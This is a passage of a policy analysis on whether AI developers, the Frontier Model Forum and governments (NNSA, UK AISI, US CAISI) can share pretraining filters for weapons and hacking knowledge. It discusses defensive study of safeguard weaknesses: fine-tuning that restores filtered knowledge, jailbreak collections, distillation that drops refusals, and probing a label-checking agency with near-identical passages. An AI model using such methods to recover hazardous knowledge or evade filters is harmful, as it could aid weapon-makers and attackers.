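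Withholding the removed documents gives only modest protection, because anyone who rebuilds the filter and runs it over a public web corpus will find many of the same documents. That risk is tolerable for WMDP, which uses stand-ins for real weapons knowledge. With a filter for the real knowledge, publishing the method and the hazardous examples would amount to publishing the dangerous documents.

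Open guard models are a poor substitute for shared filters. The ones that Tse and colleagues describe screen prompts for malicious intent and check answers for safety violations, so they are designed for deployment, not for filtering pretraining data. A virology paper contains no request and no malicious intent to detect. A classifier trained on conversations might pass the paper as harmless or flag everything about viruses. Some guard models may also be too big to run over a whole corpus. One with 8 billion parameters would need 20 times as much computing as the classifier in the example above, or about 111,000 chip-hours for 10 trillion tokens. A developer could still use a guard model to roughly label a sample of documents, have experts correct the labels, and then train a smaller classifier on the result.

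University researchers have added another free tool. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with repeated adjustments during training that made the model worse at predicting text on the subject it was not supposed to learn. The researchers used medicine as a harmless test subject. With a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as with a model that had only been trained on filtered text.

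Glarou and Jaggi have published their code, and their result would matter a lot to open-weight developers if it holds for weapons knowledge and larger models. But the technique starts from a filtered corpus and presumably also needs a supply of the unwanted text. A developer would need a good hazard filter to get either.

Developers of biological models have less shared material to reuse. Maiwald and colleagues published their settings in enough detail for others to repeat the work, but withheld their models, filtered data and fine-tuning code. They worried that releasing these would create an information hazard, since they had shown how cheaply someone can reverse a filter.

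Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, complained that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the means to do research like *Deep Ignorance* but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining (Goldman, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, 2025). She hoped that publishing the paper would help others do better.

Biderman's complaint is a little less fair to Anthropic now that the company has described its classifiers and reported how its filtered models performed. Small developers can learn from that account, but it does not give them a filter to run. Biderman also objected to the argument that training data is too vast for anyone to know what it contains. The O'Brien team's work supports her objection, because a small group searched about 410 million documents in a day and a half, though finding every hazardous document among them is much harder.

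### Who is outside the industry agreements

The Frontier Model Forum connects six large US developers. Most of the organisations in this section are outside it, including EleutherAI, Reflection AI, Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek and the university groups.

These outsiders need different things. Even without a filter, a university's 1-billion-parameter model would be of little use to a weapon-maker. Academic groups mainly need data and a way to test their methods against realistic hazards, so that their findings apply to larger models. Reflection AI trains a model large enough for a hazard filter to matter and could probably use a finished classifier straight away.

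The Chinese laboratories aren't small, but they make the strongest open-weight models. In tests by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in developing a working software exploit. It beat GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking as of June 2026. Anyone can download both models. A filter shared only among Western developers would not cover the open models that a hacker would most want.

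At least one of these laboratories, Z.AI, has endorsed filtering in principle, having co-written the framework that ranks filtering among the most durable defenses. However, the framework's example from Z.AI's own practice is a staged release. Vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems, but it doesn't remove any knowledge from the model.

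Export controls and mutual suspicion would make it hard for the US and China to share labelled hazard data. Test results and general labelling guidelines reveal less, so sharing those first would be more realistic. Tse and colleagues already call for standardized tests and shared safety guidance for open-weight models that match the best closed ones.

### Why a developer might still refuse

Some developers may not want to filter, even if the filter is free. A developer that filters accepts lower scores on some tests, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never know about it. Filtering may also achieve little if other developers don't do it. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks after filtering, while DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).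 Someone looking for a hacking assistant could download DeepSeek's model instead.

The same reasoning can justify releasing an unfiltered model. Reflection AI judged Beam partly by whether it would add to the risk from comparable open-weight models, and concluded that it would not add much. This test is sensible for a single release, but if every developer compares its model with the last one, the accepted level of risk can rise a little each time. Tse and colleagues warn that such small increases can add up.

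A shared filter could help a developer that wants to prevent misuse but lacks the experts to build one, though it won't persuade a developer that doesn't care about misuse. Reflection AI may be one of the willing developers, since it has said it will add more specific detection. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot accepted a lower score because it did not want its open weights to extend the frontier of cyber capability. If several developers adopted a filter together, each would also have less reason to fear losing users to an unfiltered rival.

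Filtering also has some commercial benefits. A developer that used a well-tested filter could give a better answer when customers or governments ask what it has done about weapons knowledge. And since fine-tuning on ordinary text did not undo the effect of the O'Brien team's filter, a business that fine-tunes a filtered open-weight model on its own data would have some assurance that it wasn't accidentally removing the safeguard.

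Filtering could also remove useful science. O'Brien and colleagues saw slight losses on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, when they filtered with the blocklist alone in both stages of training. The losses were smaller when the classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage. A broad exam could still miss a serious loss in virology that a public-health laboratory would notice.

Companies with closed models could avoid some of this loss. Rathi and Radford suggest that these companies could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users the full one. An open-weight developer could try the same, but a single leak of the full model would be permanent.

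Scientists can partly make up for the loss. A filtered model can still use text in its prompt, so a vaccine laboratory could give it the relevant papers or fine-tune it on them. An attacker who has the right papers can do the same. The laboratory has an advantage because it already has the papers and experts who can check the answers, but any change that makes it easier for scientists to restore a filtered model's knowledge will probably help attackers as well.

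The objection is strongest for cybersecurity, because defenders need to know much of what attackers know. Tse and colleagues say open weights benefit defenders, who can run the models on their own computers to look for vulnerabilities, and Moonshot makes a similar argument about securing old software that gets little attention. By contrast, very few people have a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. A shared filter could therefore be split into parts, so that a developer could adopt the chemical-weapons part without the cybersecurity part.

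Small developers also have reason to be wary of a filter that their larger rivals designed. If a regulator or a website that hosts models began to treat that filter as the minimum for responsible release, a small developer would have to run its rivals' software and accept their definition of hazardous, even if the filter didn't suit its data. Some of those rivals sell access to closed models and would benefit if the filter also made open models worse at ordinary biology. Even a neutral rule could burden small developers more. Requiring everyone to run the classifier over a whole corpus would add 13% to the computation for the 1-billion-parameter model above, but only 0.6% for Beam.

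One answer is to base the requirement on how dangerous a model could be. Tse and colleagues recommend simpler checks for models well below the frontier, which would exempt most academic work. Another is for a regulator to judge the finished model instead of the filter, by how much hazardous knowledge a tester can get out of it, including after fine-tuning. A developer could then use any filter it liked, or no filter if the model was too weak to matter. But the tester would need hazardous text for the fine-tuning and good questions about real weapons. Small developers don't have these either, so someone would still have to provide them.

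## What do frontier companies already share with each other?

The largest US developers have had a private channel for exchanging safety information since March 2025. Some of what they have produced through it, such as test questions about dangerous biology, resembles what small developers lack. The public descriptions of the channel don't mention pretraining hazard filters, but they are vague enough that the companies could have shared one without outsiders knowing.

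### The agreement of March 2025

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its mandate from the start was to build secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the Forum worked for about a year with its members' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could share and to arrange legal protections. The Forum also ran some trials, in which it helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats.

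All six members then signed the agreement, which is voluntary and at first covered only exchanges among themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a company that wants to join the Forum must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, that it has a record of safety work, and that it intends to contribute. These conditions exclude university groups and small open-weight developers, however careful they are.

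### Would a hazard filter fit the agreement?

The most detailed public account of the agreement is the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. According to the brief, shared information must relate to vulnerabilities, threats or "capabilities of concern", and the recipient may use it only for certain purposes.

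Vulnerabilities are flaws that could make a model unsafe or stop it from working as intended, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. A hazard filter is a defense, so it doesn't fit this definition, but weaknesses in the filter do. For example, a company could report that its filter misses Chinese documents, or that a little fine-tuning restores the knowledge the filter was meant to keep out.

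Data poisoning is the topic in the agreement closest to filtering. An attacker poisons data by planting text where developers will collect it, so that a model trained on it misbehaves. A company that found such documents would probably send the others a list so they could remove them from their own training data. The agreement therefore seems to allow companies to share at least one kind of list for cleaning training data. It is less clear that it allows them to share a list of hazardous documents, such as virology papers, because those are not published to attack language models.

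The Forum defines threats as attempts to access a model without permission or to manipulate it, and its examples include the likely attackers and their methods. Labelled hazard data contains no information about attackers. Even a warning that someone had tried to steal such data might not count, because the definition mentions only attacks on models.

Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, including help with CBRN weapons. Results from filtering experiments would fit this category. For example, a company might train one model with a filter and one without, and find that a particular kind of paper accounted for most of the unfiltered model's skill at growing viruses. The labelled papers are a harder case, because they would be just as hazardous if there were no AI models. Still, under the brief, information only has to "relate to" a category,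 and a company lawyer who wanted to include the papers could probably argue that they do.

The restrictions on use are less of an obstacle, because the brief lists nine permitted uses and a borrowed filter or borrowed labels could serve several of them. The last column below is a judgement, not something the Forum has stated.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do | Could it cover work on a pretraining filter? |
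|---|---|---|
| Safe development of models | Improve safety-specific development practices, for example by generating artificial data for fine-tuning | Yes, this is the most natural fit |
| Safeguards | Improve defenses against known attack methods | Partly, since a filter can make fine-tuning attacks harder |
| Model evaluations | Build benchmarks and run red-teaming exercises | Yes, to test what a filtered model still knows |
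| Safety research | Study responsible development and independent testing | Yes, for experiments |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures | Partly, for labelling guidelines |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix gaps in its own systems | Partly, to find what its own filter misses |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Detect misuse and unauthorised access | No, this suits deployment classifiers |
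| Threat detection and security | Track attackers and signs of an attack | No |
| Incident response | Prepare plans for safety and security incidents | No |

A company that received a list of hazardous documents could therefore use it to clean its corpus under "safe development of models". It is unclear whether another company may send the list, because the three categories describe information about risks, not training tools.

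Outsiders can't settle the question because the Forum has not published the agreement. The full text may define the categories more tightly than the brief does, or mention training data explicitly. The public also can't see whether members must contribute anything, or what happens to a company that uses the information for other purposes. Critics cite this secrecy as a reason not to assume the arrangement works well.

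The Forum's structure does little to reassure them. Each of its six board members works for a member company, mostly in policy or public affairs. Its revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year. Making the WMDP benchmark would have cost about 7% of that, and real weapons data would cost more to create and protect. In the Forum's favour, it has a policy against lobbying, and the research fund it supports and now manages has awarded over $9 million in grants.

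### What has changed hands

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols in the first year of sharing. The May brief added that these exchanges had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. Neither document gives an example of an improvement or says how much the companies shared, so the public has only the Forum's word for these results.

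Members have also used the agreement to develop material on dual-use prompts, meaning questions that either a scientist or an attacker might ask. The material includes datasets for testing models and documents on good practice for answering these prompts. Companies would use it on finished models, but it could also help with filters. To judge an answer about growing a virus, companies need a shared idea of how much detail is too much, and people labelling documents for a filter need the same.

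Companies can also use test questions to build a filter. A company could have a model write harmful documents based on the Forum's datasets, as Chen and colleagues did with WMDP questions, and train a classifier on those documents. The company would then need different questions to test the filtered model.

The Forum's research fund has paid for similar material. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, which its makers at the non-profit SecureBio offer to safety teams, regulators and academics. Another went to Nemesys Insights for about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. As of the annual report in December 2025, those prompts were still unpublished pending a review of their information hazards. Both datasets are for testing models and don't contain labelled training documents, but the delay suggests that a set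 of real hazardous papers would take much longer to share.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes safeguards that members were using or researching, including classifiers and keyword lists for removing dangerous training data. Its description of these filters is short and has no figures. It warns that removing everything with a possible harmful use would make a model much less useful for science and medicine, and that a model may infer dangerous information by combining harmless facts. The report recommends using filters only alongside other safeguards. After discussing filters and some more experimental methods, it says that developers rely more on protections added after deployment.

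Filters may therefore be missing from the Forum's updates because its members don't consider them very important. Anthropic has decided against relying on them for chemical and biological weapons. The members' main products are also models that they run on their own servers, where a jailbreak collection is useful immediately. A company can test a rival's jailbreak on its existing model, but it has to train a model to find out whether a rival's filter works.

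The "safety protocols" may still have included some advice about filtering. The Forum deliberately keeps the details private, so its silence is only weak evidence against this. However, a shared filter would have been an unusual achievement, which the Forum had good reason to mention in an update about its successes.

### What the Forum plans to distribute

The February update lists plans that would suit a shared filter better than the current exchanges do. The Forum wants to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, and to build more channels to governments. It also wants to develop and share "artifacts" that are too hazardous to publish. By May it was discussing a wider range of safety tools that it would "develop, host and distribute".

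Labelled hazard data and hazard classifiers would fit that description almost perfectly, but the Forum has not said that it means them. It could equally mean more test questions or a deployment classifier like Anthropic's nuclear classifier, which screens conversations rather than training data.

In 2025 the Forum divided the results of biological safety tests into those suitable for the public, those for trusted experts only, and those a company should keep to itself. A similar scheme could work for filters. A filter's overall error rate could be public, trusted developers could see which topics it misses, and the hazardous documents could stay with whoever labelled them.

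Nothing the Frontier Model Forum has published since May points towards a shared filter. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified to Congress in June 2026, and his main requests on sharing were to strengthen existing channels and to clarify what antitrust and export-control law allow (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). As of September, the Forum's *Publications* list includes summer briefs on testing models in several languages and on AI agents that use biological tools, but no title about pretraining filters or labelled hazard data.

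The latest work concerns jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Forum had proposed a severity rating modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Anthropic has also published an early draft of a severity framework, which it worked on with its partners in Glasswing, its project to help trusted security practitioners find and fix software flaws. A common scale would help companies decide which jailbreaks to report first. A similar scale would be useful for filters, since missing a news story about anthrax matters far less than missing a laboratory protocol.

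### Sharing that also protects revenue

In 2026 several companies used the Frontier Model Forum to address covert distillation, which served their commercial interests as well as safety. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own products. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) deals with people who do it covertly, often in breach of the teacher company's terms of use. For example, they might collect a model's worked solutions to hard science problems and train another model on them.

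Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies began sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. US authorities estimate that this copying costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

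Distillation also raises a safety concern, because the student can pick up the teacher's skills without its refusals and has none of the monitoring on the teacher company's servers. Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals could use the copied skills against the United States, and that anyone could misuse a copied model once its maker released the weights. Some dispute how US companies describe the problem. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), for example, has questioned the common assumption that distillation is a form of theft.

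Companies have good reason to warn each other about model copying, since someone who copies one company's model may well try the others. A warning probably takes little extra work to share, because the company has already identified the suspicious accounts. It also fits the agreement's "threats" category fairly well. Sharing a pretraining filter has few of these advantages. The company that built the filter has already paid for it and gains no revenue when a competitor's model can provide less information about nerve agents.

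Pretraining filters do, however, offer some protection against the safety problem with distillation, because a teacher model can't pass on knowledge it never had. Refusals and deployment classifiers don't help once the student has learned the teacher's skills. Filtering the teacher's data offers only limited protection, since the student's developer may have already trained it on hazardous documents from the web. But if the Forum's members are as worried about copied skills as they say, they have a reason to take filters more seriously than they did in 2025.

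### The proposed Standards Authority

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a separate organisation. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed a US-led body to test the most powerful models before release. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, it would be based on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. The proposed body could also slow the industry down if necessary.

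At first the plan involved the government. A few days after the proposal, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the companies decided to go ahead without federal oversight.

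Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating an AI safety standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* (September 2026). OpenAI confirmed the work soon afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later in September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave a target date of the end of 2026 or early 2027. The companies have tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had launched.

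*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority would set standards for pre-release testing, incident reports and the certification of independent auditors. Its reported remit does not include filters. It is unclear what the authority could do to a company that broke its standards.

The Authority could still affect filters indirectly. If its tests for open-weight models included trying to restore hazardous knowledge, developers would have a reason to build filters whose effects survived fine-tuning. A certified auditor could also inspect a company's filter on the company's own computers and report how much hazardous material it missed. Rivals and customers would then learn whether the filter worked without receiving any part of it. A common test would also force the companies to agree, at least roughly, on what counts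 as hazardous knowledge.

Only half of the Forum's members are involved in these plans. In *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Gold (2026) relayed a report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against the idea. The head of the Canadian company Cohere accused the big US laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, which raises antitrust questions. A filter distributed by such a standards body would probably attract the same suspicion. Smaller developers might trust the filter more if they had a say in its design.

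### Why a company might keep its filter to itself

The Forum's May brief acknowledges that companies share less when they fear competitive disadvantage, legal liability or punishment by a regulator. All three fears could apply to sharing a filter, and companies could fear several kinds of competitive disadvantage.

The most serious concern about sharing a filter may be that it reveals what a company trains on. Labelled examples taken from the company's corpus could show that it had collected a particular publisher's journals or a private archive. Classifier weights reveal less, but someone who can run the classifier can sometimes tell which documents it was trained on, because it tends to be unusually confident about them. Either disclosure would worry a company that fears copyright suits.

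A company could avoid much of this problem by building the shared version from public web pages and artificial documents. The shared version might then work less well than the private one, because its training examples would be less like the documents in a real corpus.

The cost of building a filter is a weaker explanation for the largest companies. Suppose that each of the Forum's six members needs filters for the same six subjects, and that each filter costs $1 million to build (an invented figure). If they all work alone, they spend $36 million between them. If each builds one filter and they swap, they spend $6 million:

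working alone: 6 companies × 6 filters × $1 million = $36 million

sharing: 6 filters × $1 million = $6 million

saving per company: ($36 million − $6 million) ÷ 6 = $5 million

A company that spends $1 billion on training a model might give up the $5 million saving, which is half of one percent of that cost, to avoid revealing anything about its data. A company could also free-ride by contributing nothing, receiving all six filters and saving $6 million. The members could prevent this by sending filters only to companies that had contributed one, but this would exclude the small developers for whom the saving matters most.

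Sharing a filter could also help a competitor commercially, though only to a limited extent, since a hazard filter doesn't make a model more capable. But a company whose filter removes dangerous virology while keeping useful virology can sell a better model to drug researchers, and it loses that advantage if it gives the filter away. Sharing the filter may also make it easier for a competitor to release an open-weight model that takes customers from the company's paid service.

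Reputation also matters, though probably less than it seems. Rivals could find mistakes in a shared filter, and a leaked list of them would be embarrassing. But the companies have already shared jailbreaks, so they are evidently willing to let competitors see some of their failures in confidence.

A smaller exchange would avoid several of these problems. Each company could send the others a few hundred public web pages that its filter had missed and a later check had caught. The others would run the pages through their own filters to see whether they had the same blind spots. No company would have to share its classifier, and a known blind spot fits the agreement's definition of a vulnerability better than a whole filter does. The sender would reveal that it had collected those pages, but this is less sensitive for public pages than for a private archive. The pages would still be a small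 set of labelled hazard data, so the Forum would have to protect them accordingly.

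## What can governments contribute, and what have they contributed so far?

Some of the knowledge that would make a hazard filter accurate is secret, so companies can't obtain it by pooling what they know. The US government has helped one company build a nuclear classifier, but the classifier checks conversations, not training data. British government researchers have helped to study pretraining filters, using public material as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. There is no public record of any government giving a developer a pretraining hazard filter or the labelled hazard data to build one.

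### Why a government can't just send a list

A company's scientists could read everything published about a weapon and still not know which details matter. Some published accounts are wrong, and some steps that look difficult are easy, while others have held up well-funded programmes. Government weapons scientists know from classified work which accounts are wrong and which steps are hard, and intelligence agencies may know what particular groups have tried and where they got stuck. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes governments as bringing deep national security expertise to the testing of its models.

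A developer that knew which information would help someone build a weapon could improve both the recall and the precision of its filter. For example, it could remove an ordinary-looking paper on a manufacturing process that solves a real problem for a weapon-maker, and keep an alarming paper that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

However, a list of such documents would help attackers, even if every document on it were public. Suppose the web has ten descriptions of one step in making a weapon, and only one of them works. An attacker who tries them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average, but only one attempt after seeing a government list that includes just the working description. The government could hide which description works by listing all ten, but then the filter would also remove the other nine, some of which might be useful to ordinary scientists.

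Keeping the information secret also has a drawback. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), companies that can't see realistic threat information struggle to design tests or decide how much risk is too much. The Forum held workshops on the subject in 2025 with a disarmament centre in Vienna. Participants discussed the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities rather than weapon design, so that they wouldn't need classified information.

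Their conclusions suggest that a filter would be less useful for these nuclear risks than for biology, because a would-be attacker's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, and knowledge matters less. A model might still help by combining scattered public facts about a facility's layout, staff and suppliers, and a filter that scores documents one at a time could easily pass all of them. Governments could therefore also help by telling developers where filtering isn't worth the lost text. The Forum suggests another approach, limiting the sensitive information that becomes public. A government could do this for its future publications, but not for copies already in web archives.

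### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024, it started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models to see whether people could misuse them, for example to develop weapons. The work took place in a top secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

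After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier.

Testing the classifier was harder, because the NNSA couldn't release classified examples and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic explains how they got around this:

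1. The NNSA supplied some example prompts.
2. Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless.
3. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the NNSA the results.
4. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the labels it expected.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

At the checking stage, the NNSA only had to indicate where it agreed or disagreed. Even those answers can reveal information, because a company could submit two passages that differ in a single number and learn which number matters. An agency that checks labels this way would need to be careful about which questions it answers, especially if it worked with many companies.

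The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and didn't flag any harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Its only errors were missed concerning prompts, so these figures also reveal the make-up of the test:

share of prompts that were concerning × 5.2% = 3.8%

share of prompts that were concerning = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%

Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If there were exactly 300, about 219 were concerning and 81 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning prompts.

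A classifier with a perfect score on 81 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag up to about 3.7% of harmless nuclear conversations, or one in 27. This estimate uses a statistical rule of thumb that when a test produces no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of trials. A classifier with a 3.7% error rate would still pass this test about 5% of the time.

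The classifier did make such mistakes in use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. At the time of the announcement on 21 August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025), Anthropic was using it on only part of Claude's traffic.

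### Whether other companies received it

Anthropic promised to share its "approach" with the Frontier Model Forum and said it was making the resources available to other leading developers. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. But Anthropic called the project a blueprint for building similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA". That falls short of a promise to hand over the indicators or the classifier, and another company might still have needed its own arrangement with the NNSA.

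Anthropic has announced that it will share its approach, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the Frontier Model Forum's other members received anything. The Forum's January 2026 nuclear report links to Anthropic's description of the approach as an example of a possible safeguard. The *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page lists the Axios story but doesn't mention distributing the classifier, and the Forum's February update on information sharing doesn't name it either. The members exchange information in confidence, so some of them may well have the classifier.

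### Turning it into a pretraining filter

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published their filtering experiment two days before the company announced its nuclear classifier. They lacked labelled documents for testing, so the NNSA's help could have been valuable. Anthropic doesn't mention using the indicators on training data in its account of the classifier.

Anthropic couldn't expect good results from simply running the nuclear classifier over a corpus. The right-hand column of the table is a judgement about what would have to change.

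| Feature | Nuclear classifier | Pretraining filter |
|---|---|---|
| Text it reads | Conversations with Claude | Papers, patents, news, scanned reports and web pages, in many languages |
| What makes text hazardous | Signs of concern in what a user asks and how the conversation develops | Content that would help a weapon-maker, whoever wrote it and why |
| Test examples | A few hundred artificial prompts | Thousands of labelled documents, including many harmless ones that look hazardous |
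| Result of a false alarm | Another tool or a person can look again | The model never learns from the text |
| Result of a miss | One conversation gets through | Every user of the model may benefit from what it learned |
| What the agency must approve | Indicators for monitoring conversations | Indicators that a company could use to collect hazardous documents |

False alarms would probably be the biggest technical problem. A web corpus contains decades of news about nuclear weapons, the kind of material that the classifier wrongly flagged in use. At a false-positive rate of 3.7%, a filter would remove 37,000 of every million harmless documents. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.1%, testers would need to run the filter on about 3,000 harmless documents without a false alarm. If an NNSA expert took five minutes to confirm each label, that would take 250 hours, or about six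 weeks of full-time work. This seems manageable for a government, although the experts would also have to check hazardous documents and repeat some of the work after each revision.

The approval in the table's last row could be harder to get, because a real document that a filter has flagged might contain several useful facts about a weapon, while an artificial prompt need not contain any. An NNSA expert who confirmed the filter's label would also be confirming that the document contains useful facts.

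### Britain's research on filters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked on pretraining filters directly. Its researchers carried out the *Deep Ignorance* study with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, and AISI lists it among its own research. AISI's Stephen Casper, a lead author, called filtering a powerful tool for balancing safety and innovation in open-source AI in the announcement by the University of Oxford (2025). In 2026, AISI published work on filtering for open-weight biological models.

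AISI contributed research skill to *Deep Ignorance* rather than secret knowledge, since O'Brien and colleagues built their filter around the public WMDP benchmark. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely the filter matches what a government weapons expert would remove.

AISI could help answer that question without giving anyone a secret list. It could ask experts with security clearance to read a sample of the documents that the public filter removed and a sample of those it kept, then publish only the filter's estimated recall and precision. The recall estimate would help small developers decide how much to rely on the public method.

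OpenAI has also given AISI sensitive material: unreleased prototypes of safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. AISI's red-teaming and biosecurity specialists used this access to look for weaknesses. The internal guidance is the closest to something a filter could use, because people who label documents also need rules about what counts as dangerous. But OpenAI shared it to improve safeguards on models in use.

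### What the CAISI agreements cover

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements with five developers. The agreements let the government test models before and after release and carry out related research. CAISI announced the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then, it had completed over 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

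The published summaries describe access to models, not to training data. They mention "targeted research", which could include filters if both sides wanted, but CAISI hasn't announced any such work.

CAISI could still test whether a company's filter had worked. Developers may give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). If a model no longer refuses dangerous questions, its answers better show what it knows. The agreements also provide for classified testing, so testers with security clearances could ask questions that no company could write, then report only a general result. That result could show the company how much dangerous knowledge its model retained, but not which documents the filter had missed.

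A government would learn more if companies described their training data. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposes that they do this before a large training run, publicly or in confidence to their home governments. Belfield's examples include how much biological sequence data the corpus contains and what the company has done to prevent data poisoning. Companies could add a summary of their hazard filter. They already have this information, so providing it would take little work, but the worries about competition and copyright that keep them from disclosing their training data would apply here too.

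### Cooperation between countries

Government institutes have cooperated across borders mainly on testing. The US and UK institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, and a wider network of institutes has since run joint testing exercises. There is no public sign that two institutes have built a hazard filter together or exchanged one. *Deep Ignorance*, on which British government researchers worked with a US-based non-profit, comes closest to international work on filtering.

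At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies from across the world agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. As Belfield explains, they promised to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, safety details that they can't publish. These could include a description of a hazard filter. But the promise is voluntary, doesn't mention shared filters or labelled data, and doesn't require governments to share what they receive with each other.

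Countries could cooperate without exchanging secrets if each tested the same public filter against its own classified knowledge and announced only whether the filter was good enough. If one country's experts approved the filter and another's rejected it, developers would learn that the two governments define the hazard differently, but not how their definitions differ.

### Could governments act as go-betweens?

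A government body could collect examples from companies that don't want to show them to each other, and have weapons experts check the labels without showing the companies any classified material. Every participant would then get a better filter than it could build alone. For this to work, the government would need the right expertise and the companies' trust. It would also have to protect what it received and stay involved for years, because new documents and hazards would keep appearing.

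Governments clearly have the expertise for nuclear weapons, where they control most of the relevant knowledge. In biology, much of the knowledge is in universities and published papers. In cybersecurity, industry experts may disagree with the government about what is dangerous. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives objected in June 2026 to US restrictions on Anthropic's newest models. They argued that the models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws but not uniquely good. A government go-between would therefore need outside experts for some parts of a filter. Even for nuclear weapons, the NNSA relied on Anthropic to turn its indicators into a classifier.

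Companies have shown some trust by giving AISI and CAISI access to unreleased models and safeguards. Sharing a filter's failures could feel riskier, because a company that reports its filter missed a tenth of the hazardous documents in a test also gives a regulator evidence against it. The Frontier Model Forum warned in a May 2026 brief that companies will share less if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report, and repeated the point two days later at a workshop held by NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

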